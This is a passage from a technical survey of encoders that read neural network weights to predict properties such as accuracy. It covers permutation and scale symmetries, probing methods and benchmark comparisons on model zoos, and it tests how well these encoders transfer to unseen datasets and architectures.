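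If rescaling multiplies the output of neuron j by q_j and that of neuron i by q_i, it multiplies the weight from j to i by q_i/q_j. ScaleGMN computes the message from j to i by multiplying the sender's features by the edge's features, so q_j cancels and the message scales by q_i, as the receiver's features do. The same cancellation kept the rescaled neuron's contribution at 9 in the example network. Finally, the readout normalises and pools the node features.

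Training on rescaled copies works much less well than building scale symmetry into the encoder. In a test by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues on ReLU networks from the CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo, it lowered the Kendall's τ of the best permutation-only encoder from 0.927 to 0.891. Scale factors have no upper limit, so random copies can't cover them all. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* reports a harder test, with random factors between 1 and 10,000. The τ of a predictor based on layer statistics fell from 0.92 to 0.52, while an encoder with built-in scale symmetry stayed at 0.92. The 2020 study of the Small CNN Zoo lacked a test like this, which rescales individual neurons without changing the network's function.

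### Attention heads and changes of basis

Transformers have a much larger symmetry. Their attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on the others through several parallel heads. If the rows of x are the vectors at each position, the layer computes

Σ_i softmax( (xW_i^Q)(xW_i^K)ᵀ ) (xW_i^V)(W_i^O)ᵀ,

where i runs over the heads, the products of queries xW^Q and keys xW^K determine how much attention each position gets, and W^V and W^O determine what is passed on. The order of the heads doesn't matter because the layer adds them up.

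Within an attention head, queries and keys appear only as the product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W^Q with W^Q M and W^K with W^K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. This is a change of basis for the queries and keys, and the values and outputs allow a second, independent one. If a head works with 64-dimensional vectors, each of the two matrices has 4,096 free entries, so the head's weights can move in 8,192 continuous directions without changing the function, compared with one direction for a ReLU neuron.

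According to a theorem in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, an attention layer has no other function-preserving changes if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. The encoder introduced in 2024 with the zoo of MNIST and AG News transformers respects all of these symmetries. Permutation-based graph encoders respect only some of them. For example, *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* gives each head its own group of nodes, so reordering the heads or reordering within a head does not affect the prediction, but a general change of basis still does.

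The hierarchical encoder is mainly designed to handle large networks. A graph metanetwork processes every weight in every round, and most equivariant encoders had handled only networks with tens of thousands of weights. One encoder from 2025 processed a model with about 111 million weights, but it had to sample 5% of the edges. The hierarchical encoder spends a few rounds on individual neurons and then merges each layer, attention head or block into one node. The merged graph grows with the network's depth rather than the square of its width, which made it possible to process image transformers with up to 86 million weights. The method becomes a predictor based on layer statistics if it skips the neuron-level rounds and merges using fixed statistics, and an ordinary graph metanetwork if it skips the merging.

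### What such encoders can compute

A built-in symmetry could also prevent an encoder from computing something useful. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, worked out when this happens for multilayer perceptrons. They call a family of encoders universal for a class of targets if, for every continuous target in the class and every bounded, closed set of weights, some encoder in the family comes as close to the target as one likes. They distinguish four classes:

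| The target depends on | Output | Example | Are the encoders universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | Numbers | Accuracy | Yes |
| The weights, but not their order | Numbers | Sum of squared weights | If biases within a layer differ |
| The function | A new function | Editing a stored image | If the networks are large enough |
| The weights, with matching order | New weights | Choosing weights to remove | If biases within a layer differ |

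The result for accuracy relies on the fact that an equivariant encoder can approximate the output of the input network's forward pass for any chosen input. If two networks compute different functions, some encoder can therefore tell them apart. A general approximation theorem then shows that the encoders can approximate every continuous target that depends only on the function a network computes.

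Accuracy is not always a continuous function of a network's weights. If a network gives every class the same score, a tiny change to its weights can alter its answer on every image. The theorem does cover smooth measures related to accuracy, such as the average probability that a network assigns to the correct class. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable encoder exists, not that training will find it with 15,000 examples.

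The second class is where the encoders can fail. Consider two networks that differ only in the weight matrix between their two hidden layers:

| Row | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Suppose that all neurons within each hidden layer have the same bias and that all the other weights are equal. Every row and column of both matrices has a mean of 0.5, so an equivariant layer treats all the ones alike and all the zeros alike, and adding more layers doesn't change this. But the first matrix has rank 3 and the second has rank 2, so no encoder of this kind can predict the rank. Dayan and colleagues use a pair of this type to prove their negative result. This doesn't contradict the result for accuracy, because all neurons within each hidden layer produce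 identical outputs and the two networks therefore compute the same function.

If a network's neurons have distinct biases, an encoder can sort them by bias, which gives all equivalent versions of the network the same list, and then process that list as an ordinary neural network would. Training with random batches almost never leaves two biases exactly equal. Biases can be equal when the weights are stored with very few bits, and they are equal in an untrained network whose biases are all zero. Dayan and colleagues note that other conditions can replace distinct biases, so a zero-bias network isn't necessarily a problem.

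They also prove that DWSNets, neural functionals and both graph designs can approximate exactly the same targets. Differences in these encoders' benchmark scores must therefore come from how easily they learn or how large they are, not from which targets their designs can represent. The proofs don't cover scale-equivariant encoders such as ScaleGMN.

### Relaxing the constraint

*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* argues that equivariance demands more than necessary. Write gθ for the weights θ after a function-preserving change g. An equivariant layer F satisfies F(gθ) = gF(θ). If the goal is only that equivalent inputs lead to equivalent outputs, it is enough that F(gθ) = g′F(θ) for some function-preserving change g′, which may differ from g. The paper calls this quasi-equivariance and builds it from two parts:

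F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ).

Here β is an ordinary equivariant layer, and α computes a function-preserving change, such as a set of scale factors, from statistics of the weights. The method is meant to loosen strict equivariance, which forces many coefficients to be equal or zero and may make an encoder less expressive. It helps only with continuous symmetries. Orderings of neurons are discrete, so an α that varies continuously with the weights can't switch from one ordering to another. The method therefore adds nothing for tanh networks, whose symmetries are all discrete.

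Predicting a property such as accuracy still requires a strictly invariant readout, which makes the argument for relaxation puzzling. An invariant readout ψ satisfies ψ(α(θ)β(θ)) = ψ(β(θ)), because α(θ) is one of the changes that don't affect ψ. The factor α(θ) therefore cancels, even after several layers. Yet the paper reports a small gain in accuracy prediction, from a τ of 0.922 to 0.926 on ReLU networks. The gain must come from a difference between the working encoder and the formula, perhaps because the encoder scales different features of the same weight differently. For tasks that output new weights, the factors don't cancel.

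### Why training settings are different

A scale-invariant encoder loses no information relevant to predicting accuracy. It also avoids a possible shortcut, because it can't use the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to infer how the network was trained. ScaleGMN ranks ReLU networks by accuracy about as well as the best permutation-only encoder, so ranking them well doesn't require this shortcut.

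The best guess about a network's hyperparameters belongs in Dayan and colleagues' second class, as does the sum of squared weights, which changes under rescaling. Permutation-equivariant encoders can approximate such targets when the biases differ, but scale-invariant encoders generally can't.

In the earlier example of f(x) = uvx, a scale-invariant encoder must give both trained networks the same features, so it can't distinguish the run that started with unequal weights. It would also lose evidence of weight decay. Under gradient flow, a decay of λ multiplies u² − v² by e^(−2λs), where s is the learning rate times the number of steps. At s = 100, a decay of 10⁻² leaves 14% of the initial difference and a decay of 10⁻⁴ leaves 98%.

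Sign symmetry in tanh networks should do less harm, since most initialization schemes draw positive and negative weights equally often. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested ScaleGMN on recognising stored images, editing them and predicting accuracy, but none of these tasks would show whether it loses information about training history. A direct test would be to train ScaleGMN and a permutation-only graph encoder on the same ReLU networks to identify each network's initialization scheme.

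## Encoders compared on shared benchmarks

Encoders with built-in symmetries keep information that layer statistics discard, but on the most widely used accuracy benchmark they predict only slightly better. Much of that advantage disappears when they are compared with well-tuned boosted trees. The advantage is larger when architectures vary or when the target depends on how the weights are arranged. The best scores come from a different approach, running each network on artificial inputs.

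### The CIFAR-10 ranking

In the usual benchmark, a meta-model ranks the networks in the CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo by test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's τ as the original papers report it. The last column converts τ into the number of wrongly ordered pairs per 10,000, which is 10,000 × (1 − τ)/2 if there are no ties.

| Meta-model | τ | Wrong pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.915 | 425 |
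| Neural functional, smaller version | 0.922 | 390 |
| Neural graph, message passing | 0.931 | 345 |
| Universal Weight Encoder | 0.933 | 335 |
| Neural functional, full version | 0.934 | 330 |
| Neural graph, transformer | 0.935 | 325 |
| ScaleGMN | 0.941 | 295 |

The newest of these encoders is the Universal Weight Encoder, which Kozyra and Bronstein designed for large networks of any common architecture (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). Its basic unit is a set of neurons that must be reordered together, rather than a single neuron. Layers joined by skip connections share one such set because the network adds their outputs entry by entry.

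All the encoders in this table beat the layer statistics. But in 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues had already reached a τ of about 0.93 using boosted trees on layer statistics, with their own split of the same collection. ScaleGMN leads those trees by about 0.01, compared with 0.026 over the layer statistics in the table, and most of the other encoders roughly match the trees.

It is not clear why the later baseline is weaker. The newer split has 12,000 networks for training, 3,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. The 2020 team could fit on 15,000, but the extra 3,000 probably make little difference. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* feeds the statistics to a neural network, and neural networks did slightly worse than trees in 2020. The choice of predictor can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues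 (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, describe their baseline as boosted trees and still report 0.914. Tuning may matter more, since the 2020 team tried 1,000 configurations.

Tuning also differs between the encoders. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues list 648 combinations of settings in their search for ScaleGMN, not counting choices such as position labels. Kozyra and Bronstein chose their settings loosely and took the scores for competing encoders from earlier papers. A difference of 0.008 between the two encoders could easily come from this difference in tuning.

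ScaleGMN has another advantage: it receives each network's activation function, because it uses different components for ReLU and tanh networks. The neural-graph paper describes all networks in the zoo as having the same activation, although half use tanh, so its encoders presumably had to infer the activation from the weights. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested the ReLU and tanh networks separately, ScaleGMN scored 0.928 on the ReLU networks, against 0.927 for the full neural functional, and 0.942 against 0.934 on the tanh networks. Access to the activation function therefore doesn't explain all of ScaleGMN's lead, although its lead on the ReLU networks is only 0.001.

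Scores for the same encoder can also differ widely between papers. On SVHN, Zhou and colleagues report a τ of 0.931 for their full neural functional, but it scored 0.864 and 0.859 when Kalogeropoulos and colleagues retrained it on the ReLU and tanh halves of the zoo. The split probably didn't cause the drop, because the smaller version of the functional and the layer statistics scored almost the same on the halves as on the whole zoo. If the lower scores are right, the best encoders beat the layer statistics by 0.02 to 0.03 on SVHN too.

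The two encoders from 2026 both score below ScaleGMN. They are the Universal Weight Encoder and the relaxed encoder in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, which reaches 0.926 on ReLU networks compared with ScaleGMN's 0.928. ProbeGen, a 2024 method by Kahana and colleagues, scores above ScaleGMN at 0.957 but is missing from Kozyra and Bronstein's comparison.

### Where layer statistics fall further behind

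Kahana and colleagues compared several methods on four benchmarks. In two of the benchmarks, the meta-model has to recognise pictures stored in small networks, and in the other two it has to rank networks by accuracy.

| Meta-model | MNIST pictures | Fashion-MNIST pictures | Small CNN Zoo (τ) | CNN Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 40% | 42% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural graph transformer | 92% | 73% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
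| The same with 128 probes | 98% | 75% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing, 128 probes | 96% | 81% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98% | 88% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

(Probes are artificial inputs that the meta-model runs through each network.)

Layer statistics score only 0.021 below the graph encoder on the Small CNN Zoo, but they correctly identify fewer than half as many digits. The typical size and spread of the weights are very useful for separating good classifiers from bad ones, but much less useful for identifying which digit a network has stored.

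The CNN Wild Park, introduced with the neural graphs, contains 117,241 checkpoints from 2,800 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ in depth, filter size, activation function and skip connections. The graph encoders score about 0.1 higher than layer statistics here, partly because they account for symmetry and partly because they receive the wiring and the activation function, which the statistics leave out. Without the activation function, the message-passing version drops from 0.804 to 0.778 and the transformer version from 0.817 to 0.728, barely above the layer statistics. A fairer baseline would combine layer statistics with a short description of the architecture.

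The evidence is mixed on whether built-in symmetry helps most when there are few networks to learn from. On networks that store CIFAR-10 pictures, with one training network per picture, ScaleGMN and the message-passing neural graph both recognise about 36% of the pictures. With 20 extra networks per picture, ScaleGMN reaches 57% and the neural graph 46%, so ScaleGMN, the more constrained encoder, gained more from the additional data. Kozyra and Bronstein's results suggest an advantage when data is scarce. With only 516 training networks from a zoo of varied transformers, their encoder reached a τ of 0.80, against 0.55 for the best competitor.

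### Transformers with a fixed architecture

For the small MNIST and AG News transformers, the main competitor to layer statistics is Transformer-NFN, the equivariant encoder published with that zoo. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* reports these values of τ, for all networks and for those with an accuracy above 80%:

| Meta-model | MNIST, all | MNIST, above 80% | AG News, all | AG News, above 80% |
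|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Transformer-NFN, relaxed | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |

Transformer-NFN beats the layer statistics by 0.024 on MNIST and 0.069 on AG News. The AG News gap overstates the benefit of symmetry, because an ordinary neural network without built-in symmetry already reaches 0.879. Transformer-NFN beats the best simple method in each column by 0.004 to 0.031. Its lead is smallest on the accurate MNIST networks, where boosted trees almost match it.

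### Rescaled weights

Layer statistics fail most clearly on ReLU networks with rescaled neurons. The full results in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* show how τ changes as the random scale factors come from wider ranges:

| Meta-model | Original | 1 to 10 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| Neural functional, smaller | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
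| Neural functional, full | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.891 | 0.601 |
| Neural graph, message passing | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| Encoder with scale symmetry | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

Encoders that account only for the reordering of neurons mostly degrade less than weight statistics do, although the full neural functional's performance drops sharply at the widest range.

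Ordinary training doesn't multiply one neuron's incoming weights by thousands and divide its outgoing weights to match, so the test matters mainly if somebody alters the weights after training, for example to disguise a model. Even then, layer statistics might still work if the weights are normalized first. Going through the hidden layers in order, one can divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their joint norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. All rescaled versions of a ReLU network then have the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons, and so the same layer statistics. The comparison doesn't include this baseline.

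### Reading large networks in windows

Most of these benchmarks use networks with a few thousand weights. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced SANE, an encoder for much larger networks. SANE extends the earlier *Hyper-Representations* encoder by splitting a network's weights into short pieces, or tokens, and processing a window of neighbouring tokens at a time. The resulting set of summaries represents the network.

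Using windows reduces computation because the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. A network with 12 million weights, split into tokens of 200 weights each, has 60,000 tokens. Comparing all of them with each other takes 60,000² = 3.6 billion comparisons, while comparing them only within 120 windows of 500 tokens takes 120 × 500² = 30 million. However, tokens in different windows can't influence each other inside the encoder.

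SANE has no built-in permutation symmetry. Instead, it learns to give similar summaries to two versions of each network, one with its neurons aligned across the zoo and one with them reordered. Each training batch contains only one window per network, to keep the batches varied. Its training zoos range from networks with about 2,500 weights to ResNet-18s with about 12 million.

According to the 2024 *Hyper-Representations*, SANE matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on several benchmarks, especially when its generated weights initialize new training runs. The comparisons include raw weights and layer statistics. The CIFAR-10 rankings above don't include SANE, so they can't show whether reading weights in windows makes it less accurate than an equivariant encoder.

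### Running the network on artificial inputs

Probing ignores the weights as such and looks at what the network does. The meta-model feeds k probes p₁, …, p_k through the input network f and predicts the target from the outputs:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(p_k)),

where C is a small neural network. With 128 probes and ten classes, C receives 1,280 numbers. Kahana and colleagues compare the approach to analysing unknown software by running it instead of reading its code.

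In plain probing, gradient descent adjusts every pixel of every probe along with C. This method already matches the graph encoders on the Small CNN Zoo, but the learned probes are no better than random ones. For the image classifiers, synthetic pictures of random overlapping shapes scored about the same as learned probes. On the Fashion-MNIST task, where a probe is a pair of coordinates, 64 random probes scored 83% and 64 learned probes scored 78%. The learned probes seem to overfit the training networks.

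ProbeGen limits this overfitting by producing all probes with one shared generator G, so that pᵢ = G(zᵢ), where each zᵢ is a learned list of 32 numbers. For images, G is a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions. The stack can compute only linear functions, but the extra layers change which solutions gradient descent finds, and the convolutions favour patterns with local structure. Adding activation functions made the overfitting worse. On the CNN Wild Park, ProbeGen reaches a τ of 0.926 with 16 probes, compared with 0.889 for 128 plain probes.

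The outputs suggest that ProbeGen predicts accuracy from a network's confidence. Accurate networks tend to give confident answers even to these meaningless pictures, while weak ones spread their probabilities more evenly. Entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures this spread. It is 2.30 when all ten classes have a probability of 0.1, and 0.54 when one class has 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. A predictor that receives only the entropy for each probe reaches a τ of 0.877 on the Wild Park.

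A classifier's confidence could be another shortcut for predicting its accuracy. Dividing the final layer's weights and biases by ten makes a classifier much less confident but doesn't change its predicted classes, and therefore its accuracy. A predictor based only on output entropy would probably underestimate the altered network's accuracy. ProbeGen receives the full outputs, so it may be less vulnerable, but the published tests don't include this change.

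ProbeGen needs no real images, but it does need the network's outputs. Running the network requires its weights, how its layers connect and which activation function they use. The same weights give different outputs with ReLU than with tanh. If the network's owner lets others submit inputs and see the outputs, ProbeGen doesn't need the weights at all. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with scores for methods that only read weights.

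Probing networks by reading their outputs works only if inputs and outputs mean the same thing in every network, which rules out a collection of classifiers with different classes. Probing also can't distinguish networks that compute the same function but have different training histories, such as the two versions of f(x) = uvx introduced at the beginning.

### Computing costs

Kahana and colleagues counted the operations that ProbeGen and the neural graph transformer need for a batch of 64 networks, using 128 probes for both. On the Small CNN Zoo, ProbeGen needed 3.4 billion operations and the transformer 94.6 billion, about 28 times as many. On networks that store MNIST digits, ProbeGen needed 0.02 billion and the transformer 63.4 billion. Running 128 probes through a classifier takes about as much computation as running 128 test images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. But fitting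 the probes requires gradients through every network in the zoo, which takes a lot of computation when those networks are large.

For encoders that read the weights, memory is the main obstacle. Kozyra and Bronstein measured the peak memory of one training step, in GiB, for encoders with about 0.2 million weights of their own:

| Input network | Universal Weight Encoder | Neural graph, message passing | Graph metanetwork of Lim and colleagues |
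|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 10 million weights | 0.55 | 2.63 | 37.47 |
| Transformer, 10 million weights | 3.78 | 20.59 | 37.81 |

The Universal Weight Encoder can compare all parts of a network because it divides the network into few parts. A transformer with 85 million weights has about 84,000 neurons but only 301 sets of neurons that must move together. The encoder also completed a training step on an image transformer with 304 million weights, where both graph encoders ran out of memory before making a prediction. These tests used random weights, so they show only that such networks fit in memory. The encoder is slower than the message-passing neural graph, with a typical step on the transformer zoo taking 0.8 seconds compared with 0.1.

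### What a benchmark near its ceiling can show

ProbeGen scores 0.957 on the Small CNN Zoo, so the weight-reading encoders have not reached the highest score possible there. A network's weights, architecture and activation function together determine the outputs that ProbeGen uses, so an encoder given all three could in principle reproduce those outputs and match ProbeGen's score.

The highest achievable τ may still be below 1. Networks that all predict the same class for every input have exactly the same accuracy, and the usual correction for ties lowers τ if a predictor gives them different scores. If a share s of the networks are tied like this, a predictor that never repeats a score can reach a τ of at most √(1 − s²), which is 0.98 when a fifth of the networks are tied and 0.92 when two fifths are. Ties may explain why most methods score lower on SVHN, where many failed networks predict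 the most common digit for every image.

τ also doesn't show which pairs an encoder orders correctly, so a small gain could come entirely from networks with nearly equal accuracy. A gain of 0.01 corresponds to 50 more correctly ordered pairs in 10,000. For a classifier with about 50% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 test images is 0.5 percentage points, so two networks 0.2 points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on a new test set. Counting only pairs that differ by at least two points would show whether an encoder's lead matters in practice.

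## Tests on unseen datasets and unseen architectures

Most benchmarks test a meta-model on networks that closely resemble the ones it was trained on. But someone with a meta-model trained on CIFAR-10 classifiers might want to use it on networks trained on other image datasets, or on a much larger architecture. The meta-model may be unable to process the new networks, may rank them badly, or may rank them well but predict the wrong accuracies.

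### New datasets, same architecture

Unterthiner and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the layer statistics of each collection in the Small CNN Zoo and applied them to the other three collections without any adjustment. These are the values of Kendall's τ:

| Fitted on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
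| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

τ is 0.85 to 0.93 within a dataset and 0.60 to 0.80 across datasets. The cross-dataset average is 0.71, which means that the trees put about 85% of pairs in the right order. This is better than one might expect, because the team only scaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The average brightness and contrast still differ between datasets, which should change the filters.

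But all four collections share one architecture and the same hyperparameter ranges. A predictor that recognised training settings from the weights would transfer between datasets where the same settings work well. Transferring a predictor fitted on the hyperparameters alone would show how much of the 0.71 this explains, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

The predicted accuracies transfer much less well than the ranking. Most MNIST networks have an accuracy above 60%, while the best CIFAR-10 network reaches 56%, so trees fitted on MNIST predict accuracies that are too high for CIFAR-10. Suppose that how well training went can be read from the weights as a number q, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that accuracy is 10 + 88q percent on an easy dataset and 10 + 45q percent on a hard one. A predictor fitted on the easy dataset predicts 80% accuracy for a hard-dataset network with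 q = 0.8, but the true accuracy is 46%. It ranks the hard-dataset networks perfectly (τ = 1), but its R² is −2.65. In this example, the true accuracies of two networks would be enough to correct the scale. However, measuring them requires labelled test images from the new dataset, which could also be used to measure the other networks directly.

### Could failed runs explain the ranking?

Failed runs are probably easy to recognise on any dataset, so they could account for part of the transfer. A predictor that separated failed networks from successful ones perfectly, but ordered the networks within each group at random, would have an expected τ of at most 0.60, whatever the share of failures. This limit holds even if all the failed networks have the same accuracy. (The correction for ties would allow a higher score if the predictor gave every network in a group the same prediction, but boosted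 trees rarely produce exact ties.) Eleven of the twelve cross-dataset scores are above 0.60, so recognising failures can't explain all of the transfer.

A predictor that divides the networks into three equal groups (failed, mediocre and good) and orders them at random within each group has an expected τ of 0.71, the same as the average across datasets. So the table doesn't show that fine distinctions between good networks transfer. A score for successful networks alone would help settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

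The trees seem to use more than the most obvious sign of failure, the largest final bias. That bias identifies failed Adam and RMSProp runs on CIFAR-10 but probably not on SVHN, yet trees fitted on CIFAR-10 rank the SVHN networks better than trees fitted on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST do.

### Do better encoders transfer better?

Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues (2023), in *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying*, repeated the cross-dataset test with several encoders, including one of their own. Averaging their scores over the four within-dataset tests and the twelve transfers gives:

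| Meta-model | Same dataset (τ) | Other datasets (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network on raw weights | 0.860 | 0.535 |
| Layer statistics | 0.899 | 0.679 |
| Neural functional, smaller version | 0.910 | 0.692 |
| Neural functional, full version | 0.918 | 0.634 |
| Set-based encoder | 0.914 | 0.710 |
| Boosted trees on layer statistics (2020) | 0.905 | 0.708 |

The full neural functional is the best meta-model within a dataset but the second worst across datasets. Its separate coefficients for inputs and outputs may let it fit details specific to one dataset. The set-based encoder transfers best, but it only matches the trees from 2020, so three years of work on encoders brought no clear improvement on this test.

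### Processing a new architecture

Like DWSNets and neural functionals, a predictor that reads the usual 56 layer statistics works on only one architecture, because it assumes four layers. One way around this is to use only the final layer, which every classifier has and which yields 14 statistics whatever its size.

The set-based encoder of Andreis and colleagues instead cuts every layer into chunks of equal size, padding the last one with zeros. Attention layers compare the numbers within a chunk and pool them into one vector. The encoder then combines the chunk vectors into a layer vector and the layer vectors into a network vector, from which it predicts accuracy. Each chunk is labeled with its layer's type and depth. The encoder has no built-in permutation symmetry, so training adds a penalty of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖² when its output f differs between weights x and an equivalent reordering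 gx.

Graph encoders can also process many architectures, but some can't process every architecture. Andreis and colleagues point out that the neural-graph encoder needs a maximum filter size to be set before training and can't process networks with larger filters.

### Ranking networks of another architecture

The ResNet test in which Unterthiner and colleagues compared training and test accuracy also measured how well their predictor transfers to very different networks. The predictor's trees were trained on small CIFAR-10 networks that take grayscale images, while the 216 ResNets, which come from an earlier study of generalization, take colour images and reach up to 93% accuracy. The trees ranked the ResNets by test accuracy with a τ of 0.28 to 0.59, which means they ordered 64% to 80% of pairs correctly. Training accuracy ranks the same networks much better, so the trees would be of little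 use to anyone with the training log.

One test used 10,000 multilayer perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 trained on SVHN, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. τ was 0.74 to 0.81 when the width doubled or halved, 0.56 to 0.70 when it changed eightfold, and 0.49 to 0.65 when only the dataset changed.

Andreis and colleagues fitted encoders on convolutional networks with three convolutional and two linear layers, then applied them to the Small CNN Zoo and to a set of vision transformers trained on MNIST. They compared their encoder with the neural graph and with a model that treats all the weights as one unordered bag, ignoring even which layer they come from:

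| Meta-model | Small CNN Zoo (τ, nine transfers) | Transformers (τ, three transfers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered bag of weights | 0.46–0.55 | 0.19–0.20 |
| Neural graph | 0.35–0.57 | – |
| Set-based encoder | 0.49–0.66 | 0.33–0.46 |

On the Small CNN Zoo, the bag of weights averages 0.51, more than the neural graph's 0.49 and not far below the set-based encoder's 0.57. Much of what transfers between these architectures must therefore be in the overall distribution of the weights. The set-based encoder's average drops only from 0.59 to 0.57 when the dataset changes as well as the architecture.

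Lim and colleagues show how far ranking and predicted values can come apart. They trained two zoos of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers each. One contains ordinary convolutional networks of varying design, and the other also includes ResNets, vision transformers and two further types. They then fitted meta-models on networks with narrow layers and tested them on wider ones:

| Meta-model | Varied convolutional: τ | R² | Mixed types: τ | R² |
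|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered bag of weights | 0.683 | 0.741 | 0.380 | 0.128 |
| Convolutional network on flattened weights | 0.760 | 0.387 | 0.566 | −0.134 |
| Graph metanetwork | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.780 | 0.768 |

The flattened-weights model ranks networks better than the bag of weights in both zoos, but its R² is worse in both. On the mixed types, its predictions are less accurate than always guessing the mean, although it still orders 78% of pairs correctly. The graph metanetwork does much better on both ranking and R². But Ma and colleagues say earlier tests on wider networks had limited success, and those networks were wider by only a small factor.

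Graph encoders don't always beat layer statistics on new architectures. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* tests predictors on unseen vision-transformer architectures with 2 to 48 million weights. Layer statistics reached a τ of 0.795 and an R² of 0.554, while a flat graph metanetwork reached 0.577 and 0.491. The hierarchical version reached a τ of 0.863 and an R² of 0.962, so it predicted both the ranking of the networks and their actual accuracies well.

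### Interfaces, modules and a compiler

Kozyra and Bronstein designed their Universal Weight Encoder for transfer between architectures. They use "interfaces" to mean sets of neurons that must be reordered together, and "modules" to mean the operations that connect these sets, such as linear layers and additions.

Working out the interfaces by hand is easy for a plain stack of layers but error-prone for modern networks, so a compiler derives them from the network's PyTorch code. Each operation constrains how vectors can be reordered. An addition requires its inputs and output to have the same order, and joining two vectors end to end creates a boundary that no reordering may cross. The compiler copies these boundaries to every vector that must share the order, until no new ones appear. Each interface is then a group of pieces between boundaries that must share the same order.

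For example, suppose three linear layers produce vectors of length 2, 3 and 5, and the network concatenates the first two and adds the third to the result. On its own, the third vector could be reordered in 5! = 120 ways. Because of the addition, its first two entries must be reordered with the first vector and its last three with the second. There are therefore two interfaces, of size 2 and 3, and only 2! · 3! = 12 valid reorderings of the three vectors together.

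Each layer of the encoder works in four steps:

1. It summarises every interface in one vector, passes messages between interfaces that share a module, and lets all interfaces exchange information through global attention.
2. It sends the results to the weights of the connected modules.
3. It updates each weight's features, using the averages of its row and column.
4. It pools the weight features and returns them to the interfaces.

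The compiler rejects operations it has no rules for, including cross-attention and rotary position embeddings, which are common in language models.

### A zoo of 1,200 vision transformers

To test transfer, Kozyra and Bronstein trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 using 100 architectures with 0.11 million to 9.1 million weights. They trained each architecture with the same 12 recipes, which combine four amounts of training data (from an eighth of the images to all of them) with three learning rates. Every run had 10,560 steps, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run.

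The meta-model predicts 60 losses for each network instead of its accuracy, one for each combination of 20 class groups and three image types (clean, blurred and noisy). For the ranking score, the 60 losses are averaged for each network, τ is computed among the 12 networks of each test architecture, and the τ values are averaged over architectures. Predicting lower losses for a generally better architecture therefore doesn't improve this score, though it could raise a τ computed over a whole mixed zoo.

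The main comparison uses 43 training architectures that every method could process within the memory limits, none with more than 2.12 million weights. The seven test architectures of similar size and the eight larger ones (2.8 to 9.1 million weights) were all new to the meta-models. Errors are mean squared errors, with each loss divided by its standard deviation in the training set:

| Meta-model | Similar size: τ | Error | Larger: τ | Error |
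|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | – | 0.97 | – | 1.55 |
| Neural graph, transformer | 0.22 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.34 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Graph metanetwork of Lim and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Neural graph, message passing, original readout | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| The same, averaging all nodes | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| Universal Weight Encoder, small | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
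| Universal Weight Encoder, large | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The large encoder ranks the larger networks almost as well as those of similar size, but its error more than doubles. Part of this increase is due to the test networks, since always predicting the mean also gives a larger error on the larger networks. The encoder's error rises from 23% to 33% of that baseline's error.

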